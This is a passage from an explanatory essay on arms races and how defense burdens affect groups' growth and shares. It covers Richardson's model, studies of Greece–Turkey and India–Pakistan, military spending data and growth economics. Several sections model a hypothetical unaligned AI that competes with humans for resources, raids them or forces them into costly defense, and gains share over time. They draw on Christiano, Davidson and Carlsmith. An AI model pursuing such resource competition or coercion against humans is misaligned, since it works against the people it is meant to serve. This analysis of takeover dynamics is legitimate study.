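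The 195 million pounds corresponds to the tipping point in the goodwill example. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (1938), Richardson redefined x as "threats minus co-operation", with co-operation including trade, travel and correspondence. On this reading, goodwill between the alliances could offset 195 million pounds of arms spending, and in 1909 their spending was only about 4 million pounds above that.

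The fit is striking, but it comes from fitting a line with two adjustable numbers to only four points. Adding the alliances together also hides who was reacting to whom. Germany and Austria-Hungary hardly increased their spending until 1912, then accounted for more than half of the total increase in 1913. Smith points out that the same kind of growth could come from domestic pressures in each country, or from both responding to a third country. Military Strategy Magazine likewise argues that the great powers' strategies drove the buildup.

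Richardson also considered a version in which each state reacts only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. In that version, arms levels always settle, however strongly the states react. He thought it inadequate because arms races do occur.

### Greece and Turkey, India and Pakistan

Later researchers had longer records and better statistics, and many studied Greece and Turkey, which came close to war several times although both belong to NATO. The newest study, *The Evolving Balance of Power between Greece and Türkiye* (Papanikos 2025), covers their military spending from 1953 to 2024. It uses Granger tests, which check whether one country's past spending helps predict the other's, beyond what the other's own past spending predicts. Turkish spending helped predict Greek spending, and a result this strong would appear only about 2 percent of the time if there were no connection.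 Greek spending did not help predict Turkish spending.

Karamanis and Kechrinioti (2023), in *The Greek-Turkish rivalry*, found that an unexpected rise in either country's military spending had no effect on the other's. They used four measures of the two countries' arms from 1960 to 2020 and a statistical model in which each country's arms can depend on both countries' past arms. Of the fifteen earlier studies of Greece and Turkey that they reviewed, six had found an arms race, six had not, and three had found partial evidence of one. One of those three, *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005), found that the two countries' spending was linked over the long run, but not in the way that Richardson's model predicts.

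India and Pakistan once looked like a better case. Smith reports earlier work that found a fairly stable reaction between their budgets from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down afterward, at about the time both became openly nuclear powers. Later studies disagree about what is left of it:

| Study | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amir-ud-Din, Sajjad and Aziz (2020), in *Revisiting Arms Race between India and Pakistan* | Decades since independence | One-sided: Indian spending shapes Pakistani spending |
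| *Rivalry Dynamics* | 1972–2020 | Each country's budget rises with its rival's and falls with its own past spending |
| Sharma and Karol | 1960–2020 | Pakistan's defense burden has no significant effect on India's spending |
| Vadikar and Bhadeshiya (2026) | Not limited to this pair; includes China | In the short run, India affects Pakistan, while India and China affect each other |

Some of this disagreement arises because researchers designing a test must decide whether to measure total spending or its share of output, which exchange rate to use, how many past years to include and what else to control for. Smith warns that results are sensitive to these choices, and that researchers can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed. Tests also have little to detect in a settled rivalry, because when both states are near their resting point, neither budget moves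 much, even if each would respond sharply to a change in the other.

Comparisons across many countries are also inconclusive. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2008) used data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. Spending by a country's declared or likely enemies had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on its defense burden. Spending across its wider "security web", meaning the neighbors and regional powers that can affect its safety, had a clear effect. Countries may therefore respond more to how heavily armed their region is than to any one rival.

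Where studies of pairs find a reaction, it is often the smaller state responding to the larger one's spending. Turkey has a larger economy than Greece, and India a much larger one than Pakistan. A one-sided reaction can't make spending grow without limit, because if b is zero then ab is zero and mn is always greater. It still costs the smaller state more. With a = 1.8, b = 0, and fatigue of 2 and grievances of 10 for both, the smaller state spends 9.5 and the larger spends 5. South Asian Voices (2025) reports that from 2015 to 2024 Pakistan spent an average of 17 percent of its government spending on its military, compared with 8.6 percent in India. These figures fit that pattern, but they don't show that Indian spending caused Pakistan's higher share.

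### Budgets, foresight and domestic politics

Richardson's equations don't limit spending to what a state can afford. If the part of their spending above 195 million pounds had kept doubling each year after 1913, the four powers would have spent about 3.2 billion in 1918, eleven times as much as in 1913. Economists usually fix this by adding national income to the equations, or by giving each state limited resources to divide, as in the guns-and-butter models.

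Income affects how much Greece spends on its military. After the 2008 financial crisis, Greece's economy shrank and its military budget fell sharply. Papanikos reports that Turkey's military budget more than doubled between 2010 and 2024, from about 10 billion to 22 billion dollars. Greece could not match this increase, which Papanikos thinks is better explained by Turkey's wish to lead its region than by any reaction to Greece.

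Some scholars reject the idea of action and reaction. Smith cites the German political scientist Dieter Senghaas, who argued from the histories of particular weapons that states arm mainly because of their own internal policies. Sharma and Karol's results for India tend to support this view. National income, population growth and wars raised Indian defense spending, and after 1974 so did the size of the central government's budget. If this view is right, Richardson's a is small and most of the spending comes from g. That would be bad for arms control, because a rival's restraint would save a state very little.

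The equations also leave out foresight. Richardson said they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A state that did stop to think might hold back because it expected a response, or build quickly because it expected none. In Fearon's model of accumulating arms, states do look ahead, and equal rivals may build up for a time and then stop. In the simplest version, each state can build one unit a year, and an attack succeeds only if the attacker has a certain multiple of the defender's arms.

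The level at which equal rivals stop arming depends on that multiple. If an attacker needs three times as many arms as its rival, one unit each is enough, because a state that built a second while the other did not would have only twice as many. If an attacker needs twice as many, they stop at two units each; at 1.5 times, they stop at three, and at 1.1 times, at eleven. In a version of the model where the outcome of a war is uncertain, they may instead fight at the start because building up to a stable level would cost too much.

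Fearon's states run into more trouble when they are unequal. Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times as many arms as the defender to win, and one state has 5 units to the other's 4. One more unit would give the stronger state 6 to 4, enough to win. The weaker state can prevent this by building too, but if it is certain to build, the stronger state has no reason to. And if the stronger state won't build, the weaker one can save its money. No fixed plan suits both, so each builds with some probability. The stronger state may eventually build in a year when the weaker one does not, and the stronger state then attacks.

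When one state can build arms faster than the other, both may build steadily at first, and the risk of war appears only later in the race.

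## When a yearly defense burden shrinks a group's share

An arms race can settle into decades of steady spending in which one side pays more than the other every year. What this does to their shares depends on how fast each group grows. Suppose group 1's resources grow at a yearly rate g₁ and group 2's at g₂, and let the *lead*, L, be group 1's resources divided by group 2's. The lead then changes at the rate g₁ − g₂:

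L(t) = L(0) × e^((g₁ − g₂) × t)

Group 1's share is L/(L + 1), so a lead of 99 means a share of 99 percent and a lead of 1 means half.

Groups grow by investing. If every 100 units of resources yield 10 units of output a year, a group that spends a fraction b of its output on defense and a fraction c on consumption grows at

g = 10% × (1 − b − c)

In Christiano's starting point, humans have 99 units and an unaligned AI has 1. If neither consumes anything, and the defense burden is 20 percent for humans and 5 percent for the AI, humans' resources grow at 8 percent a year and the AI's at 9.5 percent. The ratio of humans' resources to the AI's then shrinks by 1.5 percent a year and reaches 1 when e^(0.015t) = 99, which takes about 306 years.

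The humans' share shrinks only because their burden is heavier than the AI's. If both spent 20 percent, both would grow at 8 percent and humans would keep their 99 percent share indefinitely, although everyone would be poorer than in a world without weapons.

For a group's share to shrink, the extra burden must also come out of investment. Suppose humans spend 20 percent of their output on defense and consume 10 percent, while the AI spends 5 percent on defense and uses 25 percent for things it values for their own sake. Each invests 70 percent and grows at 7 percent, so their shares stay the same. The humans' extra defense spending comes out of their consumption instead.

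The gap also has to last. If it closed after 20 years, the lead would have fallen from 99 to about 73, which is still a share of 98.7 percent. Humans would not regain the lost third of a percentage point, but they would not lose any more.

### Counting growth instead of years

The 306-year figure depends on the assumed 10 percent return. At a 100 percent return, humans would grow at 80 percent a year and the AI at 95 percent, and they would reach parity in 31 years. It is more useful to ask how much the groups can grow before they run out of resources.

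Suppose the AI multiplies a millionfold before that happens. Humans grow only 0.842 times as fast, so they multiply by 1,000,000^0.842, or about 113,000. Their lead falls from 99 to about 11, and their share from 99 percent to 92 percent. In general, if the rival multiplies by M and neither group consumes anything,

final lead = starting lead / M^((b₁ − b₂) / (1 − b₂))

The return does not appear in this formula, so faster growth makes the loss happen sooner but does not make it larger. The AI takes 145 years to grow a millionfold at 9.5 percent a year and less than 15 years at 95 percent, but humans end up with 92 percent either way. The same holds if the return changes from year to year, as long as both groups get the same return. It also holds if each group invests only a quarter of what is left after defense. Parity then takes about 1,225 years instead of 306, but humans still have 92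 percent after a millionfold expansion.

The table gives the humans' final share, starting from 99 percent, for several pairs of burdens.

| Burdens of humans and AI | AI grows a thousandfold | A millionfold | A billionfold | A trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 1% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| 10% and 5% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| 20% and 5% | 97.1% | 91.8% | 79.0% | 55.8% |
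| 50% and 5% | 79.0% | 12.5% | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Small gaps hardly matter even over enormous growth, while a gap of 45 points ruins the majority well before a millionfold expansion is over.

Humans' share of resources can shrink even if nobody takes anything from them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano observes that most resources are still unclaimed, so whoever goes faster gets more of them. He says that if property were fully secure and people cared only about what they already owned, they could opt out of the race and take things slowly.

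A limit to growth also limits how much of its share a group can lose to defense spending. Once every resource has an owner, the groups have nothing left to expand into, so defense spending reduces consumption rather than growth. This is true only if each group can still protect what it has.

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Capturing all of the sun's energy would allow roughly a billionfold expansion, after which burdens of 20 and 5 percent would leave humans with a 79 percent share. If the groups then did the same at a hundred billion other stars, the humans' share would fall to about 6 percent, though either burden is unlikely to stay fixed for so long.

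A security measure that delays growth for a fixed number of years reduces a group's share far more when growth is fast, while one that takes a fixed fraction of output does not. Christiano gives the example of two countries, one ten years ahead in technology, and expects the leader to reach space first and claim more of it. If humans stop growing for ten years to check that their systems are secure, while the AI keeps growing at 9.5 percent a year, humans go from having 99 times the AI's resources to 38 times, which is still 97 percent of the total. If the AI instead grows at 95 percent a year, its resources multiply more than 13,000-fold over the ten years, and humans end up with less than 1 percent.

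### When the rival is also the attacker

The burdens in the table are fixed, but a defender's actual burden depends on the size of its attacker. By the burden formula, an AI that spends 5 percent of its output on attacks can impose a 20 percent burden on a group 99 times its size only if the cost-exchange ratio, r, is 396, more than three times the ratio for firing Patriot missiles at Shahed drones.

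If r stayed at 396, the humans' burden would rise as their lead fell. Combining the burden formula with the growth rates gives

dL/dt = 10% × a × (L − r)

where a is the fraction of its output that the attacker spends on attacks. With a at 5 percent, defense would take up all of the humans' output after about 47 years, when they were still 20 times as large as the AI. The 306-year figure is therefore much too hopeful for a case in which one growing rival causes the whole burden.

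But by the same equation, the peaceful group's lead grows if r is smaller than that lead. At r = 10, each dollar spent on attacks costs the defender ten, yet an AI that spends half of its output on attacks imposes a burden of only 5 percent on humans. The attacks slow the AI more than they slow humans. The AI grows at 5 percent a year while humans grow at 9.5 percent, and within twenty years the human lead rises from 99 to about 252.

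A rival that could attack but doesn't may be a greater danger. Humans might have to keep up their defenses while the AI spends nothing on arms and invests everything. In the earlier example, a wall that makes every attack unprofitable takes a third of the defender's resources when attack is half as effective as defense. If humans had to spend that fraction of their output on defense every year and the AI had no such burden, their share would fall to just under half by the time the AI had expanded a millionfold. If attack were only a tenth as effective as defense, the burden would be 9 percent and humans would keep about 97 percent.

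### What models of conflict over time add

The calculation so far takes the defense burdens as given. Several economists have built models in which groups choose, in each generation, how much to fight and how much to accumulate.

*Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1996) follows two dynasties, a potential predator and its prey. Among the generations of prey that tolerate predation, those with more secure property accumulate capital faster. Later generations may choose to deter predation completely. Their property is then perfectly secure, but they accumulate capital more slowly than earlier generations because deterrence takes a lot of resources.

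This result concerns the prey's growth, which can move in the opposite direction from its share. In the earlier wall example with a 99-to-1 lead, full deterrence made the large side poorer but raised its share, because the raider no longer got any loot. A group that wants to keep its share should compare what it would spend on defense with what its rival would gain if it were undefended.

In his 1995 work on the breakdown of anarchy, Hirshleifer asks whether rivals can coexist without a ruler. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, one cause of breakdown is conflict so decisive that only one side wins. Repeating the guns-and-butter contest, with each side's winnings becoming its resources for the next round, shows how this could happen. At a decisiveness (m) of 1, the 99-to-1 contest leaves the sides with 81 and 9 after one round, about 42 and 19 after two, and about 15 each after three, when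 the rich side has lost its entire advantage.

At m = 4, a side that starts with 20 percent falls to 15, then 11, then 8. Here the poor side loses share, and one side eventually has nearly everything. (A side that starts above roughly 31 percent catches up instead, so even a very decisive contest does not always end anarchy.)

In these repeated contests, each side looks only at the current round. Eggert, Itaya and Mino (2010), in *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation*, cite a similar criticism of Hirshleifer's approach, that it has no equations for how anything changes over time. In their own model, people look ahead. They share a stock of something like land or fish, and each divides their time between adding to the stock and claiming a larger part of it. The economy settles into partial cooperation, in which people both produce and grab, and they grab less when they are more patient.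 Since the contenders are identical, grabbing makes everyone poorer without changing anyone's share, just as equal burdens do.

Patience can also make rivals more aggressive. Eggert and colleagues describe a two-period model by Skaperdas and Syropoulos in which rivals fight harder over today's output because whoever gains more today has more resources tomorrow. Compounding has this effect wherever groups know about it, since a percentage point of share is worth more if it will grow.

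Lee and Skaperdas (1998) treat arms as a kind of capital that competes with productive capital. As Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain, forts, barracks and siege machines last for years, and for much of history they were more sophisticated than anything in civilian use. A society that accumulates them has less to invest in farms and workshops, which can slow its long-run growth.

Suppose a group needs arms worth a fifth of its productive resources, and 5 percent of its arms wear out each year. While the group grows, it has to replace worn-out arms and buy more to match its growing resources. If those resources return 10 percent a year, this takes 25 percent of output, and the group grows at 7.5 percent. When growth stops, replacement alone takes 10 percent of output. Durable arms therefore take a larger share of output during growth, when a difference in burdens can still change groups' shares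 of resources, and the group that needs the larger stock of arms falls behind.

Gonzalez (2005) considers producers who might refuse a better technology, even a free one, because rivals could respond by making relatively more guns. In the earlier guns-and-butter example, the side that became more productive lost share but still consumed more than before. It would therefore refuse the technology only if it cared about its share or feared what its stronger rival might do later.

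Refusing the technology also slows a group's growth. If the technology would have raised the return from 10 to 11 percent, refusing it has the same effect as a defense burden of about 9 percent. The group then loses share to any rival that feels safe enough to adopt it.

In a model by Sturzenegger and Tommasi that the survey also covers, people devote less in total to appropriation when their starting resources are unequal. The guns-and-butter model gives the same result. At m = 1, a 99-to-1 pair spends 10 of its 100 units on guns, compared with 50 for an equal pair. A large group that lets its lead shrink may therefore face a heavier defense burden later.

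### Why the erosion may stop early

An attacker that lives only on what it steals cannot grow faster than its victims forever. Suppose producers spend 20 percent of their output on defense, lose another 5 percent to raiders who produce nothing, and grow at 7.5 percent a year. If the raiders save everything they steal, they grow faster at first, but their income depends on the producers' output. Their holdings therefore settle at about 7 percent of the producers', leaving the producers with about 94 percent of the total. This limit does not apply to a rival that also runs its own farms and factories, as Christiano's unaligned AI presumably would.

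Larger groups have an advantage when defense has a fixed cost. Suppose two groups each need a warning system that uses 0.01 units of output a year. The large group produces 9.9 units a year and the small one 0.1, so the system takes about 0.1 percent of the large group's output and 10 percent of the small group's. The large group's lead grows until both groups are rich enough that the expense is negligible. Large groups don't have this advantage when costs rise with the number of people or places to protect.

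Another objection is that arms are a form of influence, so the money a group spends on them is not wasted. Suppose arms never wear out and count toward a group's resources at full price. In the case with burdens of 20 and 5 percent, the humans' share after a millionfold expansion is then 93 percent instead of 92. Counting the arms raises the lead by a factor of about 1.2, but the lead keeps shrinking as before. The objection is stronger if the arms can win their owner something, such as a better bargain over unclaimed resources. Specialized defenses like shelters and air filters would help little with that.

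### Christiano's one-time advantage

Humans also care more about the present than an AI with long-term goals might. In the growth formula, consumption slows a group's growth exactly as defense does, so an AI that consumed nothing would seem to gain on humans every year. Christiano thinks such differing priorities give the AI only a one-time advantage. In his example, an AI ends up with 10 percent of long-run influence instead of 1 percent, and he thinks a majority could take back the difference.

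He counts only people's preferences about the long term, in reasoning that Wei Dai quotes in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose 90 of the humans' 99 units belong to people who want to enjoy them soon, and 9 to people as patient as the AI. The 90 units eventually drop out of the competition. The other 9 grow as fast as the AI's single unit, so the AI's share rises to 10 percent and stays there.

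Dai calls this answer too glib, because even a single loss could destroy much of the future's value if people would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term. Christiano replies that he does worry about people neglecting the long run, and is particularly concerned that some will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

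The argument also doesn't apply to defense. Patient people can choose not to consume, but they must defend themselves to keep what they have. If the 9 patient units have a defense burden of 20 percent and the AI's unit has one of 5 percent, a millionfold expansion cuts the patient units' share from 90 percent to about 50 percent. Two disadvantages that each look tolerable can together lose them half of future resources. A majority could take resources back from a rival that can defend itself only if attacking took few enough resources.

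### When larger groups grow faster

All of these calculations assume that a group's return does not depend on its size. Forethought considers a world in which it does. Davidson argues that once AI and robots can do all human work, a country can turn output into more labor, which produces more output. Its growth rate would then rise as it grew. In his simplest model, a country's output follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

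where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so the largest economy grows fastest and ends up with nearly everything. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

Defense burdens matter much less in such a world. If each group's growth rate is multiplied by the fraction of its output left after defense, a larger group that spends 20 percent on defense loses its advantage over a smaller group that spends 5 percent only when it is less than 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, times as large. A larger group with more than 54 percent of the total would pull away despite its heavier burden. Humans with 99 percent would not face gradual erosion of their share.

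Davidson himself raises several objections to the model. Countries trade, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow any country that produces less than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter. He thinks it could pass half if it led in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs, though a leader might accept a temporary fall in output while it learned to do so.

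The objection he finds most convincing is that countries behind the frontier can copy the leader's discoveries. American AI companies would probably sell their services to factories in Germany and elsewhere, and most of the new machines would then be built abroad. He concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

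A gap in defense burdens erodes a group's share when the groups' returns are close together, and copying brings those returns closer. A majority that shares its technology with a rival therefore has more reason to care about its defense costs than one that can keep its discoveries to itself.

A LessWrong commenter replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects less copying once AIs do all the sensitive research, because no human researchers will be left to leak it and spies will have no way in. They think even a small nation with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That condition leaves out the whole cost of defense. Forethought also deliberately sets military intervention aside. But a country on course to dominate the world would give all the others a reason to threaten it, and its defense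 burden would probably be heavy just when it needed to invest.

Davidson's other route to dominance depends on the limit to growth. A country that is temporarily ahead could claim the solar system's resources while it has, say, 90 percent of world output, and would then keep 90 percent after the others caught up technologically. A temporary defense burden can similarly do lasting damage if it is heavy while groups are dividing up the last unclaimed resources.

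### Expansion into space

If most resources lie in other galaxies, a group's share depends on how soon its probes arrive. Happy lives use up resources, so a civilization that creates them along the way could lose this race to one that wants only to expand. It can avoid this by waiting to create them until there is nowhere left to go. Until then, its probes can travel and copy themselves as fast as anyone's, carrying a small set of instructions for building something worthwhile later.

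The instructions add almost nothing to a probe's mass. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would arrive a hundredth of a light-year behind its rival after a journey of 10 billion light-years. The expansion of the universe puts all but a finite number of galaxies out of reach, so the probes would run out of galaxies to reach long before the delay mattered. Without that limit, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones.

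The same reasoning applies as in the millionfold case, but here the gap is tiny and growth has a limit. This gap comes only from having different goals. If the slower civilization also had to guard every star it settled while its rival did not, the gap could be billions of times larger.

The "locusts" in Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* might gain speed in another way, by burning each galaxy they reach to travel 1 percent faster to the next. Over 10 billion light-years, that would put them 100 million light-years ahead. A civilization with other plans could copy them early on, when burning one galaxy might win it many more, but it would have no reason to burn the last galaxies it reached. How much the locusts would gain depends on the physics of space travel, and Carlsmith says he is not an expert in it.

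Whether a defense burden shrinks a group's share also depends on how easy settled galaxies are to defend. Carlsmith says people often assure him that war in space favors the defender, and he is surprised by their confidence. If they are wrong, a civilization next to locusts would need a large arsenal. The locusts would need weapons too, and if both sides spent the same fraction of their output on them, the arms race would slow both equally and leave their shares unchanged. The neighbors would lose share if attacking took so few resources that the locusts could force everyone else to stay heavily armed by spending a small part of their own output.

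## What military burdens have been, who paid and what happened to growth

Most states have much lower military burdens than the 20 percent in the earlier examples. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, estimates that the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025. This was 2.5 percent of world output, the highest share since 2009, and came to $352 per person.

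| State | Military spending, 2025 | Burden, 2025 | Burden, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | $84 billion | 40% | 3.7% |
| Algeria | $25 billion | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| Israel | $48 billion | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Russia | $190 billion | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| United States | $954 billion | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Germany | $114 billion | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| China | $336 billion | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Japan | $62 billion | 1.4% | 0.9% |
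| Switzerland | $7.6 billion | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Mexico | $14 billion | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Mexico and Switzerland have the lightest military burdens among the 40 largest spenders. A few countries spend nothing. Iceland, for example, belongs to NATO but has no armed forces (Euronews, 2025).

Ukraine's military burden rose from 3.7 to 40 percent in nine years, so a light burden in peacetime does not reliably show what a country may have to pay later. Ukraine could hardly have managed this without its partners, which gave or lent its government $52 billion in 2025, about a quarter of its output. Russia spends more than twice as much as Ukraine, but its burden is less than a fifth of Ukraine's because its economy is so much larger.

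China's burden has stayed at about 1.7 percent for a decade, yet its military spending rose by 62 percent after inflation because its economy grew. American spending rose by only 11 percent over the same period. The American burden is 1.4 percentage points higher than China's. At the 10 percent return used earlier, that difference would slow American growth by 0.14 percentage points a year even if every extra dollar came out of investment. Over 50 years, this would leave the American economy about 7 percent smaller relative to China's.

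The gap may soon widen. According to Business Today's *Global military spending hits record $2.89 trillion*, Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, and President Trump's proposal for 2027 could bring the total to $1.5 trillion, or 4 to 5 percent of American output.

Some of these figures are rough. Russia classifies about 79 percent of its national defense budget, and Iran pays for part of its missile and drone programs with oil money that its official budget leaves out. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor and excludes civil defense, policing and veterans' benefits.

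### The Cold War and the Soviet burden

Burdens were heavier during the Cold War. The United States spent about 14 percent of its output on defense in 1953, during the Korean War, and about 6 percent at the height of the Reagan buildup in the 1980s. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) lists the 1964 burdens as 9.0 percent for the United States, 7.0 for Britain, 6.7 for France and 5.5 for West Germany. All four burdens are now less than half their 1964 levels.

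The Soviet burden was heavier than the American one by the 1980s, but nobody knows by how much. The Soviet government published a defense budget of about 20 billion rubles a year, which few outsiders believed. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a figure of 77 billion.

The CIA made its own estimates by counting Soviet soldiers, tanks and ships and working out what they cost in rubles. Until 1976 it put the burden at 6 to 8 percent of output. It then learned that Soviet weapons cost far more to make than it had assumed and that the forces were about twice as expensive as it had thought, so it raised its estimate of the burden to 11 to 13 percent. The forces were no larger than before, so the higher figure was a sign of inefficient factories.

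By the mid-1980s the CIA estimated that the Soviet military took 15 to 17 percent of the country's output. Gorbachev later spoke of 18 percent of national income, although the Soviet definition of national income left out many services. Some of the CIA's critics thought the true burden was a quarter of output or more, partly because they thought the Soviet economy was smaller than the CIA believed. If it was only two thirds as large, a burden of 15 percent was really about 22 percent.

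In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, William Easterly and Stanley Fischer (1995) found only tentative evidence that defense spending contributed to the decline, although people often blame this burden for the Soviet collapse. They give more weight to how Soviet planners invested. Planners kept adding machines, but machines were poor substitutes for workers, so each new one added less output than the last. A state with a heavy defense burden can therefore lose share mostly for other reasons.

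### Guards at home

Military budgets leave out most of what people spend to protect themselves from their neighbors, employees and customers. In *Guard Labor*, Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev (2006) tried to count everyone whose work is to enforce claims to property rather than to produce something. They included soldiers, arms makers, police, prison staff and private guards. They also included workplace supervisors, because part of a supervisor's job is to make sure employees do what they are paid to do. They counted prisoners too, and the unemployed, because the threat of losing a job helps to discipline workers.

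On this definition, guard labor made up about a quarter of the American labor force in 2002. Much of the total depends on how one classifies supervisors, who also plan, teach and solve problems. In a 2014 article for the *New York Times*, Bowles and Jayadev used a narrower definition that excluded supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed. They counted 5.2 million guard workers in 2011, about 3.4 percent of the labor force. About a million of them were private security guards, nearly twice as many as in 1980.

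The narrower figure matches the defense burden better, though it counts workers rather than money and omits locks, cameras and software. It also includes the military, so the 3.4 percent overlaps with the military budget. By contrast, military budgets leave out almost all the security costs of the Kenyan farmers in Dyer's trial.

### Why it is hard to tell whether arms slow growth

Suppose a safe country spends 1 percent of GDP on defense and grows at 3 percent a year, while a country with a hostile neighbor spends 5 percent and grows at 1 percent. Attributing the whole 2-point gap in growth to defense spending would overstate its effect, because the hostile neighbor also frightens away investors and disrupts trade. If each point of defense spending lowers growth by 0.1 points, the 4 extra points account for only 0.4 points of the gap, and the threat accounts for the other 1.6. The threatened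 country might grow even more slowly without its army.

The bias can also run the other way, because a fast-growing country collects more taxes and can afford more weapons. Arms and growth may then rise together even if arms don't contribute to growth. Military spending can also put unemployed people to work in a recession. Armies train mechanics and pilots who later take civilian jobs, and military research produced early versions of the internet and satellite navigation.

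The economist Emile Benoit started the modern debate in 1973. He compared 44 developing countries between 1950 and 1965 and found, to his surprise, that those with heavier defense burdens tended to grow faster. He suggested that armies taught useful skills and built roads that civilians could use. But some of the most heavily armed countries also received much foreign aid, which could have paid for both the arms and the growth.

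Saadet Deger and Ron Smith (1983), in *Military Expenditure and Growth in Less Developed Countries*, used data on 50 developing countries from 1965 to 1973 to try to separate military spending's direct effect on growth from its effect through saving. They estimated several equations together and found that the direct effect was positive but small, and that lower saving reduced growth by more.

Later reviews disagree about the overall effect. *Military Expenditure and Economic Growth* (Aynur Alptekin and Paul Levine, 2012) pooled 169 estimates from 32 studies and found no support for a negative effect in poorer countries and some support for a positive effect in richer ones. *The Effect of Military Expenditure on Growth* (Sefa Awaworyi Churchill and Siew Ling Yew, 2018) pooled a larger set of estimates and found that military spending slowed growth on average, though it also found more favorable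 results for richer countries. Many of the underlying studies compare countries without fully accounting for the threats those countries face, and pooling studies does not remove a bias they share.

Paul Dunne and Nan Tian (2015), in *Military Expenditure, Economic Growth and Heterogeneity*, tracked 106 countries from 1988 to 2010. Following each country over time removes the effect of fixed differences between countries, such as a permanently dangerous location. Heavier military burdens went with slower growth in both the short and the long run. This is better evidence than Benoit's, but it doesn't fully account for threats that change from year to year.

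The evidence on research is more favorable to military spending. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen (2019) studied industries in rich countries and firms in France. They used changes in defense research budgets, which governments set mostly for military reasons, to estimate how public research funding affects private research. A 10 percent increase in government funding led firms to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research, and productivity rose. The benefits also crossed borders, so a country that pays for military research may speed up its rivals' growth along with its own. But this result applies to research, and most of a military budget goes to other things, such as wages, fuel and equipment.

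### An effect too small to see

The results of these studies may differ partly because the effect is small. If a country raises its burden by 2 points and takes all of the money from investment that would have returned 10 percent, it loses 0.2 points of growth a year. Growth varies far more. In one sample of countries that experienced conflict, yearly growth in consumption had a standard deviation of about 7.7 points. With 33 years of data on one such country, its average growth rate is uncertain by about 1.3 points. Averaging across 60 such countries still leaves an uncertainty of about 0.17 points, nearly as large as the effect.

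A study could therefore miss a real cost or mistake it for a benefit, even if that cost would matter after compounding for long enough.

A group's growth may depend more on where its defense money comes from than on how much it spends. Olson and Zeckhauser mention in a footnote that defense spending and investment together seemed to make up a nearly constant percentage of national output. If so, each extra dollar for defense meant a dollar less for investment, and defense spending slows growth most when it displaces investment.

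Britain has cut foreign aid to pay for its military, and the cut probably has little effect on British growth. Germany has exempted military spending above 1 percent of output from its limit on government borrowing, so it can spend more now without cutting much else. But some of the people who lend to the German government might otherwise have invested in private businesses, and taxpayers will have to pay the interest.

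### What conflict costs

A country that spends too little on defense may suffer losses from war. Hess (2003), in *The Economic Welfare Cost of Conflict*, estimated how much consumption people lose to conflict, using data on 147 countries, mostly from 1960 to 1992. He first estimated how wars, genocides, revolutions and violent changes of government affected growth in consumption per person. He then calculated how each country's consumption would have grown without them, and what fraction of their current consumption people would permanently give up for that peaceful path.

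The figure averaged 8 to 9 percent in the 62 countries that had some conflict and 0.7 percent in the other 85, which would gain only from faster growth elsewhere. The average for all 147 countries is about 4 percent. Individual figures range from 65 percent in Iraq and 40 percent in Angola to 3.2 percent in the United States and less than 1 percent in Greece.

The American figure comes from a small difference in growth. Hess estimates that American consumption per person would have grown 2.37 percent a year in a peaceful world instead of 2.04 percent. The value of this difference depends on how much people discount the future, and Hess assumes a rate of 8 percent a year. With a rate of 4 percent, his formula gives an American cost of about 5.3 percent instead of 3.2 percent.

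Hess's figures don't measure the cost of arms budgets, because he assumes that peace would leave consumption at today's level. He notes that lower military spending would allow people to consume more. He also compares the real world with one in which every country is at peace, so his figures don't show what a single country would gain by disarming. He leaves out deaths and grief, which is one reason he calls his estimate a lower bound.

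His results help show what a successful defense might be worth. A large war on a country's own territory reduced consumption growth by 4.6 points when it began, 11 points in each further year and 3.4 points when it ended. A war with one further year would leave consumption permanently lower by about 17 percent. At a discount rate of 8 percent, an extra burden of 3 percent would be worth paying if it prevented one war like this roughly every 70 years.

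Blomberg and Hess (2010), in *The Economic Welfare Cost of Conflict*, repeated the analysis with 184 countries and data from 1950 to 2004. The average cost in countries with conflict was again about 9 percent, and the cost for the United States rose to 4.5 percent. But large wars at home no longer had a statistically significant effect on growth, a result they called somewhat surprising.

A war can also harm countries that stay out of it. *Price of War* (2024) finds that war destroys capital and reduces productivity where armies fight, and that nearby countries' imports and exports fall by several percent of their prewar output. A peaceful group may therefore have reason to pay for its neighbor's defense as well as its own.

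### Who pays in an alliance

An army that deters an invader protects every member of an alliance, whoever pays for it. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that if each ally considers only its own interests, the alliance buys too little defense and the largest member pays more than its proportional share.

Suppose two allies have outputs of 200 and 100, and each wants defense to make up a tenth of everything available to it, including any protection it gets free from the other. On their own, the larger country would spend 20 and the smaller one 10.

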